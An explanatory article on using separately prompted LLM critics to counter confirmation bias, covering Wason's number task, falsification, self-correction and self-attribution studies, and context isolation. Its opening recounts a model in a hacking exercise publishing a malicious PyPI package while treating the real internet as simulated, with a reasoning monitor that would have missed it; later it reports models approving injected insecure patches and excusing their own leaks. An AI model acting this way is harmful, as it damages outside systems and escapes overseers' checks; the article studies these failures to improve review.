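# Separately prompted LLM critics that propose and test rival explanations

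## What a separate critic is and which bias it is meant to correct

A separately prompted critic is a second call to a language model, made to check whether the output of an earlier call, the generator, is wrong. That output may be an answer, a document, a piece of code or a conclusion from data. The critic receives the output, usually with the evidence behind it, and a request to propose other explanations and test them. It does not receive the conversation or reasoning that led to the output. This separation is meant to correct confirmation bias, which psychologists first described in people as the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that favour a hypothesis they already hold.

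In September 2026 Anthropic published an unusually detailed case of this bias. Its model Claude Mythos 5 was working on a hacking exercise. According to its prompt, it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and by action 30 the model had reached the real internet. In a run of almost 1,900 actions, it opened an account on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed. Its written reasoning treated nearly all of this as a simulation. At action 81 it noted that the site's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet", but one action later it concluded that the internet was probably simulated after all. When security scanners installed the package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

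Anthropic then showed each tool output from the run, alone, to separate instances of the same model and asked whether it pointed to a real or a simulated system. These instances labelled 79% of the outputs real. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly marked incoming evidence as real three times, about 1% of all actions. The comparison is imperfect because the separate instances were answering a direct question and the original was not. Anthropic partly addressed this by pausing the run at many points and asking the model, with everything it had written still in place, whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the upload, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might, but by action 250 only about 15% did. A direct question was evidently not enough to undo the effect of the accumulated text.

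### Context, turns and what a new call starts with

That accumulated text is the context, meaning all the text available to a model when it produces a reply. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the data used in training. In each turn, the input contains the whole conversation so far plus the user's new message, and the model's reply becomes part of the input for the next turn. So when a user types "are you sure?", the model's input includes its own earlier answer. By default, recent Claude models also keep the reasoning from earlier turns.

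The model retains nothing between calls. OpenAI describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic tells developers to send the full history every time. A conversation seems continuous because software resends the old text or links to a stored copy. If the developer leaves that text out, the same model answers the new call with no access to the previous one.

A separate critic depends on context isolation, which means keeping the generator's conversation and reasoning out of the critic's context. A second model call does not guarantee this. Anthropic tested a monitor, a separate model that reads another model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor would have missed the incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. A new chat window may not be isolated either if the application's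 memory feature inserts material from earlier conversations.

### Wason's number rule

The Mythos 5 case mostly concerns how a model interprets evidence it already has, whereas the classic experiment on confirmation bias concerns which evidence people look for. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology undergraduates that the triple 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule and asked them to discover it. They proposed their own triples, wrote down a reason for each, and were told whether each triple fitted the rule. They announced a rule once they felt highly confident, and if it was wrong they continued, for up to 45 minutes in all.

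The hidden rule was "increasing numbers", but most students started with a much narrower guess. One tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5, heard "yes" each time, and announced that each number is two more than the one before. She would have kept hearing "yes" however many such triples she tried, because every triple that rises by two also fits the hidden rule.

Six of the 29 students were right on their first announcement, and 21 had found the rule by the end, according to the summary in *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026), which reports a similar bias in language models. Wason compared the students' triples with the reasons they had written down. He counted a triple as compatible if it fit the student's current hypothesis, as 6, 8, 10 fits "increasing by two", and as incompatible if it did not, as with 2, 4, 7. The mean ratio of incompatible to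 compatible triples was 1.79 for the students who were right first time and 0.24 for the 22 whose first announcement was wrong (one student never made an announcement). Fifteen of those 22 had tried no incompatible triples.

I would not put all of the difference down to the kind of test.

The six successful students also ran more than twice as many tests before announcing a rule, eight on average against fewer than four, so patience may explain part of their success. In more than half of cases, the first triple after a wrong announcement still fitted the rule that Wason had just rejected. Three students announced the same rule again in different words, apparently taking it for a new one. A critic's list of "alternatives" can likewise repeat one explanation in different words.

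### When a compatible test can refute

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected that using compatible tests is not a mistake in itself. These tests fail in Wason's task because the true rule is broader than people's guesses. If the true rule is narrower than the guess, only a compatible test can expose the error. The table uses "increasing by two" as the hypothesis and varies the true rule.

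| True rule | Can a compatible test refute the hypothesis? | Can an incompatible test refute it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broader: increasing numbers | No | Yes, with 2, 4, 7 |
| Overlapping: three even numbers | Yes, with 1, 3, 5 | Yes, with 4, 6, 2 |
| Narrower: consecutive even numbers | Yes, with 1, 3, 5 | No |
| Identical: increasing by two | No | No |

The tester usually cannot tell which row applies, but Klayman and Ha show that a rough idea of how common the phenomenon is can still help. Suppose 50 of a program's 1,000 functions are faulty, and a hypothesis about the cause picks out 50 functions, 30 of which are faulty. The hypothesis then wrongly includes 20 functions and misses 20. Checking a function it picks out has a 40% chance of refuting it (20 in 50), while checking one it passes over has about a 2% chance (20 in 950). In general, if a hypothesis covers about as many cases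 as the truth does, compatible tests are more likely than the other kind to refute it whenever the phenomenon occurs in fewer than half of all cases.

"Try the opposite" is therefore a poor standing instruction for a critic. A claim that a generated function sorts any list may be too broad, so the useful test is another list, preferably an awkward one. A claim that a new database driver causes the crashes may instead be too narrow. Looking for crashes on machines with the old driver might reveal that, while watching more machines crash with the new one would not. In both cases, Klayman and Ha advise choosing the test most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong, whether or not the test case fits the hypothesis.

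### Falsification and the need for rivals

Both papers draw on the idea of falsification, which the philosopher Karl Popper made central to the scientific method. A general claim rules out certain observations, and making even one of them refutes the claim. Observations that the claim permits cannot prove it, however many there are, because other claims permit them too. In Wason's task, the experimenter's answers were always accurate, so a single contrary answer was decisive. Real tests are less reliable. A program can fail a unit test because the bug is in the test, so a critic that reports a refutation has to allow for the test being wrong.

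Surviving a test is worth something only if the result would probably have been different had another explanation been true. In terms of odds:

odds after the test = odds before × p(result if the claim is true) / p(result if the rival is true)

If the observed result has a probability of 0.9 under both explanations, the fraction is 1 and the test doesn't change the odds. If the probability is only 0.1 under the rival, the odds rise ninefold. Without a rival, the fraction has no denominator, so a long list of passed checks can be very weak evidence that a conclusion is right.

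The geologist Thomas Chamberlin argued in the 1890s that investigators should consider several working hypotheses at once, because those with only one grow fond of it and start forcing the facts to fit. In 1964 the biophysicist John Platt turned this advice into a procedure he called strong inference. The investigator devises alternative hypotheses, designs an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, runs it cleanly, and repeats the process with whatever remains. Later critics objected that Platt exaggerated how closely successful fields followed this method, but this challenges his history more than his logic. Chamberlin's concern about fondness may not apply to a language model, but the model's claims still need to be tested against rivals. The LLM critic proposes a rival, called a counter-hypothesis, which is a specific explanation that would account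 for the same evidence if the generator's claim were false.

An agent can gather the right evidence and still reach the wrong diagnosis. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models simulated networks of 20 invented genes, each with one hidden fault, and let them run experiments before naming the fault. One agent suspected a gene labelled G008 and tested it in three directions. Each result matched the true fault better than it matched G008, yet 14 experiments later the agent named G008. Across networks where an experiment could separate the true fault from a rival, 91% of runs included at least one such experiment, but only 30% of those runs ended in the right diagnosis.

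To find where the models went wrong, Gogleva and colleagues gave them a complete experimental record and two candidate causes. When the record also stated what each cause predicted, the models chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time. When they had to work out the predictions themselves, they chose correctly 51% to 74% of the time. The models are no longer the newest (Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at diagnosis), so the exact figures may be out of date. Still, the result suggests that it is easy to compare explanations with the evidence without first spelling out what each one predicts.

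### Precision, recall and F1

A critic that objects to everything will catch every error but be useless, so any assessment needs at least two numbers. Precision is the share of the critic's objections that are right, and recall is the share of the real errors that it finds. Suppose a document contains 8 errors and a critic raises 12 objections. Of these, 6 identify different real errors and 6 are false alarms, or objections to something correct. Precision is 6/12, or 0.50, and recall is 6/8, or 0.75.

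F1 combines the two into one score, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.60

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. If the critic had raised one correct objection and stopped, its precision would have been 1.00 and its recall 0.125. The ordinary average of those would be 0.56, but their harmonic mean, F1, would be 0.22. F1 also weights precision and recall equally, which is questionable when a missed error does far more harm than a wasted check. And calculating recall requires knowing how many errors the document contains, which a critic's user rarely knows.

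### The procedure in outline

In practice the job has six steps.

1. **Export the output.** Save the generator's answer, document or code in a form that makes sense to a reader who never saw the conversation, together with the data or sources behind it.
2. **Choose what the critic sees.** Open a new call and decide how much of the task, the evidence and the generator's conclusion to include. The generator's conversation and reasoning stay out.
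3. **Choose the model.** The critic can be the same model with a fresh context or a different model. A fresh context removes what the generator wrote, but not the errors that two calls to one model share.
4. **Ask for rival explanations.** Each should be specific enough to be wrong, and should differ from the generator's claim in substance as well as wording. Intelligence analysts have a related method, analysis of competing hypotheses.
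5. **Test them.** Write down what each rival predicts that the original claim does not, then run the code, query the data or check the source.
6. **Decide on the objections.** A judge, meaning the person or model that decides whether the output or the objection is right, accepts or rejects each one before anybody changes the output.

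## When a model's check of its own work cannot be relied on

A model's check of its own work can fail in two ways. The model may run only tests that its conclusion would pass whether or not it was true, or it may have good evidence and still judge its own output too leniently. One-sided testing is a fault in how the model gathers evidence, and a better instruction can reduce it without a second call to the model. Lenient judging depends more on where the output appears in the conversation, and a fresh context changes that.

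### How one-sided the tests are

Jhaveri and colleagues measured one-sided testing with a version of Wason's number task. They tested eight models in eleven configurations, because they ran three Qwen3 models both with and without thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Each game began with a triple of numbers that fitted four rules, including the hidden one. For example, the triple −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of three". On each of 45 turns, the model stated its current guess at the rule and then proposed a triple. It then received feedback on whether the triple fitted the hidden rule, but never on whether the guess was right. Each of the 80 test games counted as solved if the model stated the correct rule at any point.

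Without further help, success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without thinking mode to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All eleven configurations ran more compatible tests than incompatible ones. Their ratios of incompatible to compatible tests were between 0.14 and 0.72, well below that of the people who solved Wason's original task at the first attempt. GPT-4o solved 11% of the games, all with its first guess, so the tests it ran afterward didn't help it find any more rules.

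Configurations that ran more incompatible tests solved more games, and the relationship was clearer among models in thinking mode. But when Qwen3-8B switched to thinking mode, its success rose from 6% to 21% even though its ratio of incompatible tests fell from 0.35 to 0.15. Better reasoning about the answers it received presumably made up for a worse choice of tests.

The ratio is also an imperfect measure of bias. Some of the hidden rules were narrow, such as "all end with 1", and Klayman and Ha's defence of compatible tests applies to those. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that their target rules are generally broad.

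In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) criticised earlier work on this point and designed a game to avoid the same problem. The game used categories of things instead of numbers. The player might see a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsius glis, all vertebrates, when the hidden rule is "animals". As in Wason's task, the natural first guess is too narrow. Twelve models played 100 games of up to 20 turns each. The best, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75%, and the best model without extended reasoning solved 41%.

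The share of tests that models predicted would confirm their guess was 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat and between 66% and 82% for the models without extended reasoning. Across the twelve models, this share correlated with success at −0.78. The link between one-sided testing and failure therefore holds in a game where one-sided testing is actually the wrong strategy. Extended reasoning did not guarantee better results, since two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, did worse than every model without it.

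### Instructions that widen the search

A correlation cannot show that more incompatible testing would help, so Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to change the models' behaviour with two instructions that psychologists had developed for people.

In Think-in-Opposites, the model is told to pick one feature of the example, construct a triple with the opposite feature, and test whether it also fits the rule. If the example is 12, −36, −36 and the feature is that the last two numbers are equal, the model might try 2, 4, 6. If that triple fits too, this would suggest that the rule doesn't require the last two numbers to be equal.

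In Dual-Goal, the model has to find two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for triples called MED. DAX triples fit the hidden rule, and MED triples are all the others. After each test the model receives "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". A triple outside the hidden rule is no longer a wrong answer, because it is an example of MED, which the model also has to describe.

| Configuration | Games solved, no added instruction | With Think-in-Opposites | With Dual-Goal |
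| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of six in thinking mode | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Average of five without it | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | 41% | 61% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B, without it | 33% | 36% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 78% | 78% |

The paper's abstract reports an average rise from 42% to 56%, which matches only the six configurations in thinking mode. Across all eleven, the average rises from about 32% to 39%. Think-in-Opposites raised success in ten configurations and left it unchanged in the other. Dual-Goal lowered it in three of the five without thinking mode, most sharply in Qwen3-32B, which then solved only the games it guessed correctly at the start. The required format allowed those models one or two short lines per turn, so they had no room to work out what a second rule implied. Most current models reason before answering, so the thinking-mode results are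 more relevant.

A smaller experiment suggests that failing to think of the right rule matters at least as much as failing to test it. The researchers gave three Qwen3 models a list of twelve candidate rules, said that all were equally likely, and allowed only four tests. With no further instruction, the models solved 69% to 79% of these games, compared with 21% to 41% in the main experiment. Luck explains some of this success, because five random guesses from the list would include the right rule about 42% of the time. But Think-in-Opposites now added only nine percentage points for the smallest model, none for the middle one and two for the largest.

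Models can also keep the habit without the instruction. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models on tests that a model had proposed under Think-in-Opposites, then gave the fine-tuned models the ordinary prompt. The 32B model's success rate on the number task rose from 41% to 64%. The 8B model's rate rose from 21% to 35% after training on its own outputs, a gain that narrowly missed statistical significance, and to 59% after training on the 32B model's outputs.

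How well this carried over to other tasks depended on the model. In the Blicket test, a game from developmental psychology, the player places objects on a machine to discover which ones switch it on, and in what combination. Fine-tuning raised the 32B model's score from 57% to 77%, but the untrained model scored 86% with the instruction alone. The 8B model's score rose only from 32% to 34%. In mathematics, the 8B model's final score rose from 33% to 60% on the AIME 2025 competition problems and from 30% to 40% on the harder Beyond AIME set, while the 32B model's gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

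The mathematics result is weaker evidence about self-checking than it may appear. After each wrong answer, the researchers told the model that it was wrong and let it try again, up to five times. The model therefore only had to look for another approach, without having to detect the error itself, as a critic must.

### What isolation could add to the search for evidence

All of these instructions worked inside a single conversation that still contained the model's earlier guesses, so someone who only wants a wider range of tests may not need a separate critic. Neither Jhaveri and colleagues nor Bertolazzi and colleagues compared their players with a fresh call that took over the testing, so any extra benefit from isolating the critic has to be inferred from other evidence.

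Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small fictional worlds in which a program set the right answer and wrote 19 to 29 short documents, some supporting that answer and some misleading. Agents searched these documents with a limited number of steps. In one experiment, each agent answered the same questions both without a hint and with a wrong hypothesis from the user. The wrong hypothesis lowered accuracy by 42 to 44 percentage points for the two GPT-5.6 models, 34 for Qwen3-Next and 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5. It caused no detectable loss for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, so susceptibility to a mistaken starting point varies by model.

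Xiao and Yu also recorded where each search went wrong. With the wrong hypothesis in place, the smaller GPT-5.6 model's searches turned up a document supporting the right answer 55.5 points less often, and the larger one's 41 points less often. Both models were testing the hypothesis one-sidedly. Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 turned up such documents as often as before but still gave more wrong answers. They went wrong later, in choosing which documents to open or in weighing them. In exploratory trials, an added instruction could make a model open more opposing documents but answer less accurately, so telling a model to look at the other side doesn't ensure that it will draw the right conclusion.

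A long conversation leaves behind more than a hypothesis. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu gave agents either a record of ten steps of work along a dead end or a neutral record of the same length and shape. The dead-end record made Opus 5 less likely to switch to a productive strategy by 15 points and Qwen3-Next by 63.5, but made no difference for MiniMax M2.5. Since the neutral record was just as long, the effect came from the record's content. Context isolation removes this kind of material, but it removes the hypothesis only if the person setting up the critic also withholds the generator's conclusion.

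An agent can find the right rival explanation and still fail to use it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro tested a published claim on data it had generated, and announced that it had refuted the claim because no model scored above 85%. In its log, the agent considered whether the artificial data might be harder than real data and called this plausible. It then dismissed the idea with three arguments, none of which addressed the difficulty of the data. The agent already had the decisive evidence, since an earlier version of its dataset, with larger and easier signals, had produced a score of 100%.

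### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether a model treats its own errors differently from other people's by planting the same wrong answer in two places. In one condition, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as "What is the answer of 1 + 1? The answer is 3", and the model replies. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the experimenter inserts the wrong answer at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. If the model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, a lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

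Tsui measures the difference as a blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

On very simple questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the correct final answer 99.7% of the time when the error was the user's and 42.7% of the time when it was in the model's own reply. The blind spot is the relative drop between these two rates, 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%. A value of zero would mean that the location of the error made no difference.

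Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The tests ranged from questions a child could answer, to altered solutions to school mathematics problems, to real mistakes that other language models had made on harder problems. Models trained to reason at length had a small or slightly negative blind spot.

Appending the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. With errors in its own turn, Qwen3-14B averaged 12% accuracy without thinking mode. Adding "Wait" raised this to 87%, slightly above the 84% it reached in thinking mode. The word made the model likely to continue with a correction, without removing anything from the context or involving a second model.

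Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five widely used collections of example conversations, the typical reply contained no words that might introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while the typical example in two large collections of reasoning traces contained 30 to 170 such words. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%.

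This comparison is a weak guide to reviewing finished work. The model has to respond to an error in the user's message, but nobody asks it to check its own turn, and it may simply stop after "The answer is 3". The 64.5% therefore measures how rarely these models stop to correct themselves unprompted, and asking for a check already fixes part of that problem.

Planted errors are also easier to catch than natural ones, because they are often errors the model would not make itself. In a second test, Tsui took mistakes that three small models (Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) had made and put them in the user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Without the two hardest sets of competition problems, the range for mathematics was still only 10.5% to 12.5%.

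Llama-3.1-8B corrected 65% of the planted errors in school mathematics when they appeared in the user's message, but about 10% of its own natural errors in a collection of mathematics problems. Most of these natural errors seem to have come from a lack of knowledge. This result matters as much as the 64.5% for anyone planning to use a critic, because moving an error out of the model's turn helps only if the model can recognize it.

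Tsui calls the 4.3% to 10.8% a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. The range may well understate how many errors a critic would notice, because the score required a correct final answer. A reply that rightly objected to the mistake and then made another would have counted as a failure. The three models are also very small by current standards. Even so, the result is a reason not to expect a fresh context alone to expose most of a model's errors.

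### Rating its own work

A reviewer doesn't usually wait for the model to correct itself. It asks for a verdict. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied such verdicts in ten models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The bias in their title is a tendency to rate the same output more favourably when the conversation presents it as the rater's own. They compared three arrangements:

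- **Same turn:** the model produces something and rates it in the same reply.
- **Previous turn:** the output stands in an earlier reply by the model, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Fresh context:** a new conversation begins with the output in the user's message.

In the main coding test, models wrote patches for real software issues and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. The project's own tests then showed which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives a score of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

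The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a fresh context, 0.92 when the patch was in a previous turn, and 0.89 when the model rated it in the same turn. This means that the model rated a failing patch above a passing one in about 1, 8 and 11 of every 100 pairs, respectively. Ratings rose most for failing patches, so the model was most lenient on the patches that a check needs to catch. The paper is unclear about which model produced these figures. According to a caption, GPT-5 rated its own code, but the text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the rater.

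The effect was sometimes much larger. In another test, the researchers planted code comments that asked for insecure changes and kept the cases in which the model complied. In one setting, judging its own work made a model five times more likely to approve such a patch. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

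Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. This is compatible with reasoning models doing well on Tsui's benchmark, because the two results concern different behaviour. A reasoning model has learned to stop and reconsider as it works, but that doesn't mean it will be impartial when asked to grade the finished product.

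The placement of the text explains only part of the bias. When one model's code appeared in another model's turn, the second model's ratings often showed little or no bias. The effects were strongest when a model rated something it had actually written. Testing a self-checking system on a fixed set of examples from elsewhere will therefore make it look more reliable than it is. Results were mixed on essays that the models had not written, and seven of the ten models judged open-ended text more harshly when the conversation presented it as theirs.

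The same model separated good code from bad almost perfectly when given the same patch in a fresh context, which is encouraging for critics. Tsui's natural errors were far harder to correct, but there the models were weaker and had to find the right answer themselves, which can be much harder than recognising a faulty patch. Khullar and colleagues also used short, simple tasks with a single action to rate, and a reviewer may have far less to go on in a long project. Their scores don't show whether a model in a fresh context would identify the actual fault, which is closer to what the Cross-Context Review experiment set out to measure.

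### Labels that name the author

Being told "you wrote this" does not seem to explain the bias. Khullar and colleagues presented insecure code in a fresh context and changed only whether it was attributed to the model itself, another model, or nobody in particular. A given model's average scores typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. In the search experiments by Xiao and Yu, describing identical earlier work as the agent's own or as someone else's had no detectable effect on whether the agent changed strategy.

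By contrast, all ten judge models in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) gave higher scores to text labelled as their own than to text labelled as another's. Six of them both raised the score under their own label and lowered it under the other. For Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only the increase was reliable, and for GPT-5.5, only the decrease was. The results may differ partly because scoring a text for qualities such as originality leaves more room for taste than judging whether code is secure.

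Labeling an argument as a model's own can also make the model more likely to change its answer. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven models arguments against their answers, presented either anonymously or as the model's own earlier reasoning. Models changed their answers more often when the argument was attributed to them, by 7.1 percentage points on average, and the increase appeared in all seven. Models seem to give extra weight to text presented as their own, even when it contradicts their latest answer. The effect of labels is not settled, but no result here suggests that a critic works better when told it is reading its own output.

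### A preference that survives a fresh context

Self-attribution bias is easy to confuse with self-preference, which is a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over others'. Experiments on self-attribution keep the text the same and change how the conversation presents it. In a typical self-preference experiment, a model judges its own text against others without being told who wrote them.

The best-known early study is *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). As Khullar and colleagues summarise it, GPT-4 could recognise its own writing, and the study linked this ability to a preference for that writing. Later researchers proposed a simpler explanation, that models give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, as their own text is. The preference can extend to models from the same family, which write in a similar style.

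A stronger model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so measuring bias fairly requires an independent standard of quality. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, most judges favoured models of their own family more than people and unrelated judges did. But in the study of labels, which controlled for confounding factors, the apparent self-preference mostly disappeared once the researchers excluded two judges that were poor at telling good texts from bad. The remaining judges tended to mark their own texts down slightly for originality, though this result depended on the choice of statistical model.

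A fresh context removes the signs that the critic wrote the text, but the text still has a familiar style and rests on the same assumptions. If self-preference is the problem, fixing it requires a different model or an external check.

### From failed self-correction to conditional success

The idea that a model could improve its answers by criticising them spread quickly in 2023. It rested on the plausible assumption that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) tested the idea with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on school mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Without outside feedback, the models' revisions did not improve their answers and sometimes made them worse, as can happen when a model doubts its right answers as readily as its wrong ones.

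Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed research up to May 2024 and explained why earlier results had looked promising. Some papers gave the model information it would never have in real use, such as whether its answer was correct. Others began with a weak prompt, so the "correction" achieved only what a better prompt would have achieved at once. Excluding these cases, they found no study in which a prompted model reliably corrected itself on general tasks using only its own feedback, and they identified producing good feedback as the bottleneck.

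By that standard, the mathematics experiment by Jhaveri and colleagues also used information that would be unavailable in practice, since a real user can't rely on being told which answers to retry. The experiment can still test whether a model explores alternatives.

The survey did find that self-correction worked when the model had reliable external feedback, such as the results of running code, or had been trained at large scale to correct itself. It also worked when the task split into parts that the model could verify separately, such as a question with several answers. In all three cases, the model can base its check on something besides its general impression of its own work.

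Results with newer models are less negative. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found that revising without outside feedback improved performance on complex reasoning, word games and tasks with explicit constraints. The gains were most consistent where the model could easily verify an answer. Stronger models sometimes gained little, and weaker ones sometimes couldn't revise well. It is no longer accurate to say that models can't correct themselves, but their self-checks are still least reliable where users have the fewest other ways to check an answer.

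A model that sounds self-critical is not necessarily right. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models tried to tell which answer came from a teenager, then explained their reasoning after learning which one it was. They blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 explanations. DeepSeek V4 was the most openly self-critical, mentioning stereotypes or stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, but its judgments also followed the stereotype most closely.

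## Deciding what the critic may see

Even with context isolation, someone has to decide what to show the critic besides the output. The candidates are the user's original request, the source data, any earlier reviews, and the generator's reasoning, stated confidence and name. Any of these may help the critic find an error, but may also reintroduce the generator's interpretation, which the fresh context was meant to remove.

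### Cross-Context Review

Few experiments vary what a reviewer sees while keeping the model the same. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.6. Its test set had 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors: a wrong fact, a contradiction, something that would fail in its intended setting, a passage that readers could misunderstand, and an omission. One function, for example, counted Saturdays as business days.

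The same model then reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions.

| Condition | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh session | Output only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | Full history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with request | Output and original prompt | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | Full history and first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

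In the first version of the paper, the output-only reviewer, run in a fresh session, beat all three alternatives. Song later rechecked the records and published a correction. In the corrected analysis, the output-only reviewer robustly beats only a second review in the same session (p = 0.004). Its lead over a single self-review could easily be chance (p = 0.26), and its lead over a reviewer that was also given the request falls just short of significance (p = 0.057).

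The correction results from excluding one run. Song ran the reviews through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the main session copied the findings into result files without saving the reviewers' raw replies. For the third run of the single self-review, 92% of the finding descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote those files, so Song could not confirm that they were unedited output from a review. That run had an F1 of 19.4%, compared with 25.7% and 28.6% in the other two. With it included, all three comparisons would be significant, so the broader claim depended on the least trustworthy data in the experiment. The remaining runs have no raw replies either, and their scores vary a lot. The output-only reviewer scored 37.2%, 25.0% and 23.7% in its three runs, and ranked first only once.

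Language also confounds the comparison, because the same-session reviewers wrote in Korean, following the conversation, while the fresh ones wrote in English. English may have helped the model reason, but the scoring program compared the words of each finding with a Korean list of errors, so the English reviews probably missed some matches. Even the one robust result compares an English review with a Korean one, so it does not isolate the effect of context.

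The experiment therefore supports getting a second review in a new session, though the benefit was smaller than the work on self-attribution bias might have suggested. Perhaps finding an unspecified error in a tutorial is harder than rating a patch, and a fresh context helps less when the reviewer could not find the error anyway.

### The original request

Surprisingly, the fresh reviewer that knew the request scored almost five points lower than the one that didn't. Language can't explain the gap, because both wrote in English. Song hypothesizes that any material from the production stage anchors the reviewer. The gap could also be due to chance, since the reviewer with the request had the best score of all in the third run.

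The choice of errors may matter more. Among the examples Song gives are the Saturday bug, a login token signed with the wrong key, and a script that credits OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic created. All three are wrong whatever the user asked for. A test made up of such errors can reveal a cost of reading the request but has little chance of revealing a benefit. (The request did not help with planted omissions either, where the reviewer who had it found 13% and the one without it 19%.)

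Real work contains errors that are visible only to someone who knows the requirements. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) examined 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix issues in open-source Python projects in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*. Of these, 101 attempts failed the official tests, and in 76 cases the fault was an omission. One issue required a database lookup in the web framework Django to reject anything other than true or false. The agent's patch checked whether the value was in (True, False), but Python treats 1 as equal to True, so 1 still got through. The patch looks sensible, and a reader who doesn't know that 1 must be rejected has no reason to object.

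Reviewers who saw only the patch missed most omissions. On nine real omissions, Llama-3.1-8B accepted every patch and GPT-4.1 caught 27%. In 15 artificial cases, Guo and colleagues told the reviewers which piece was missing, and both models then caught every case, up from 7% and 53%. An automatic critic won't be told exactly what is missing, but the result is a reason to give it the request as a list of separate requirements to check, rather than as a paragraph of background.

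Withholding the request has another drawback. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) points out that finished code does not record which alternatives failed or which tests represented the user's need, so reviewers have to infer its purpose from the code. A critic that infers the purpose from the output will tend to choose one that the output fulfils.

The first message is not always enough either, because users add and drop requirements as they go. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes a system that infers a developer's intent from the conversation, the plans and linked requirement documents. The system leaves the code change out of that step to avoid circular reasoning. But the conversation includes the agent's replies, which may already misstate what the user wanted, so the user's own messages are a safer source.

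On balance, the critic should see the user's request, with any guess about the answer removed. A user's wrong hypothesis can mislead a model, as it did in Xiao and Yu's search experiments.

### The output, and when to hide it

A critic has to read an essay or a program to judge it. But when the output is a diagnosis, a number or a list of facts, the critic can do part of its work before seeing the generator's answer.

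Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, built an early version of this idea with the now long-outdated Llama 65B. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its claims, answers those questions and then revises the draft. If the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, one checking question is "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" The model answers Chicago and removes her from the list.

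In the "joint" form of the method, the model writes and answers the questions in one prompt that also contains the draft. In the "factored" form, each question goes into a separate prompt without the draft or the other answers, so the model cannot copy from them. A further variant adds a call that compares each answer with the draft and marks inconsistencies.

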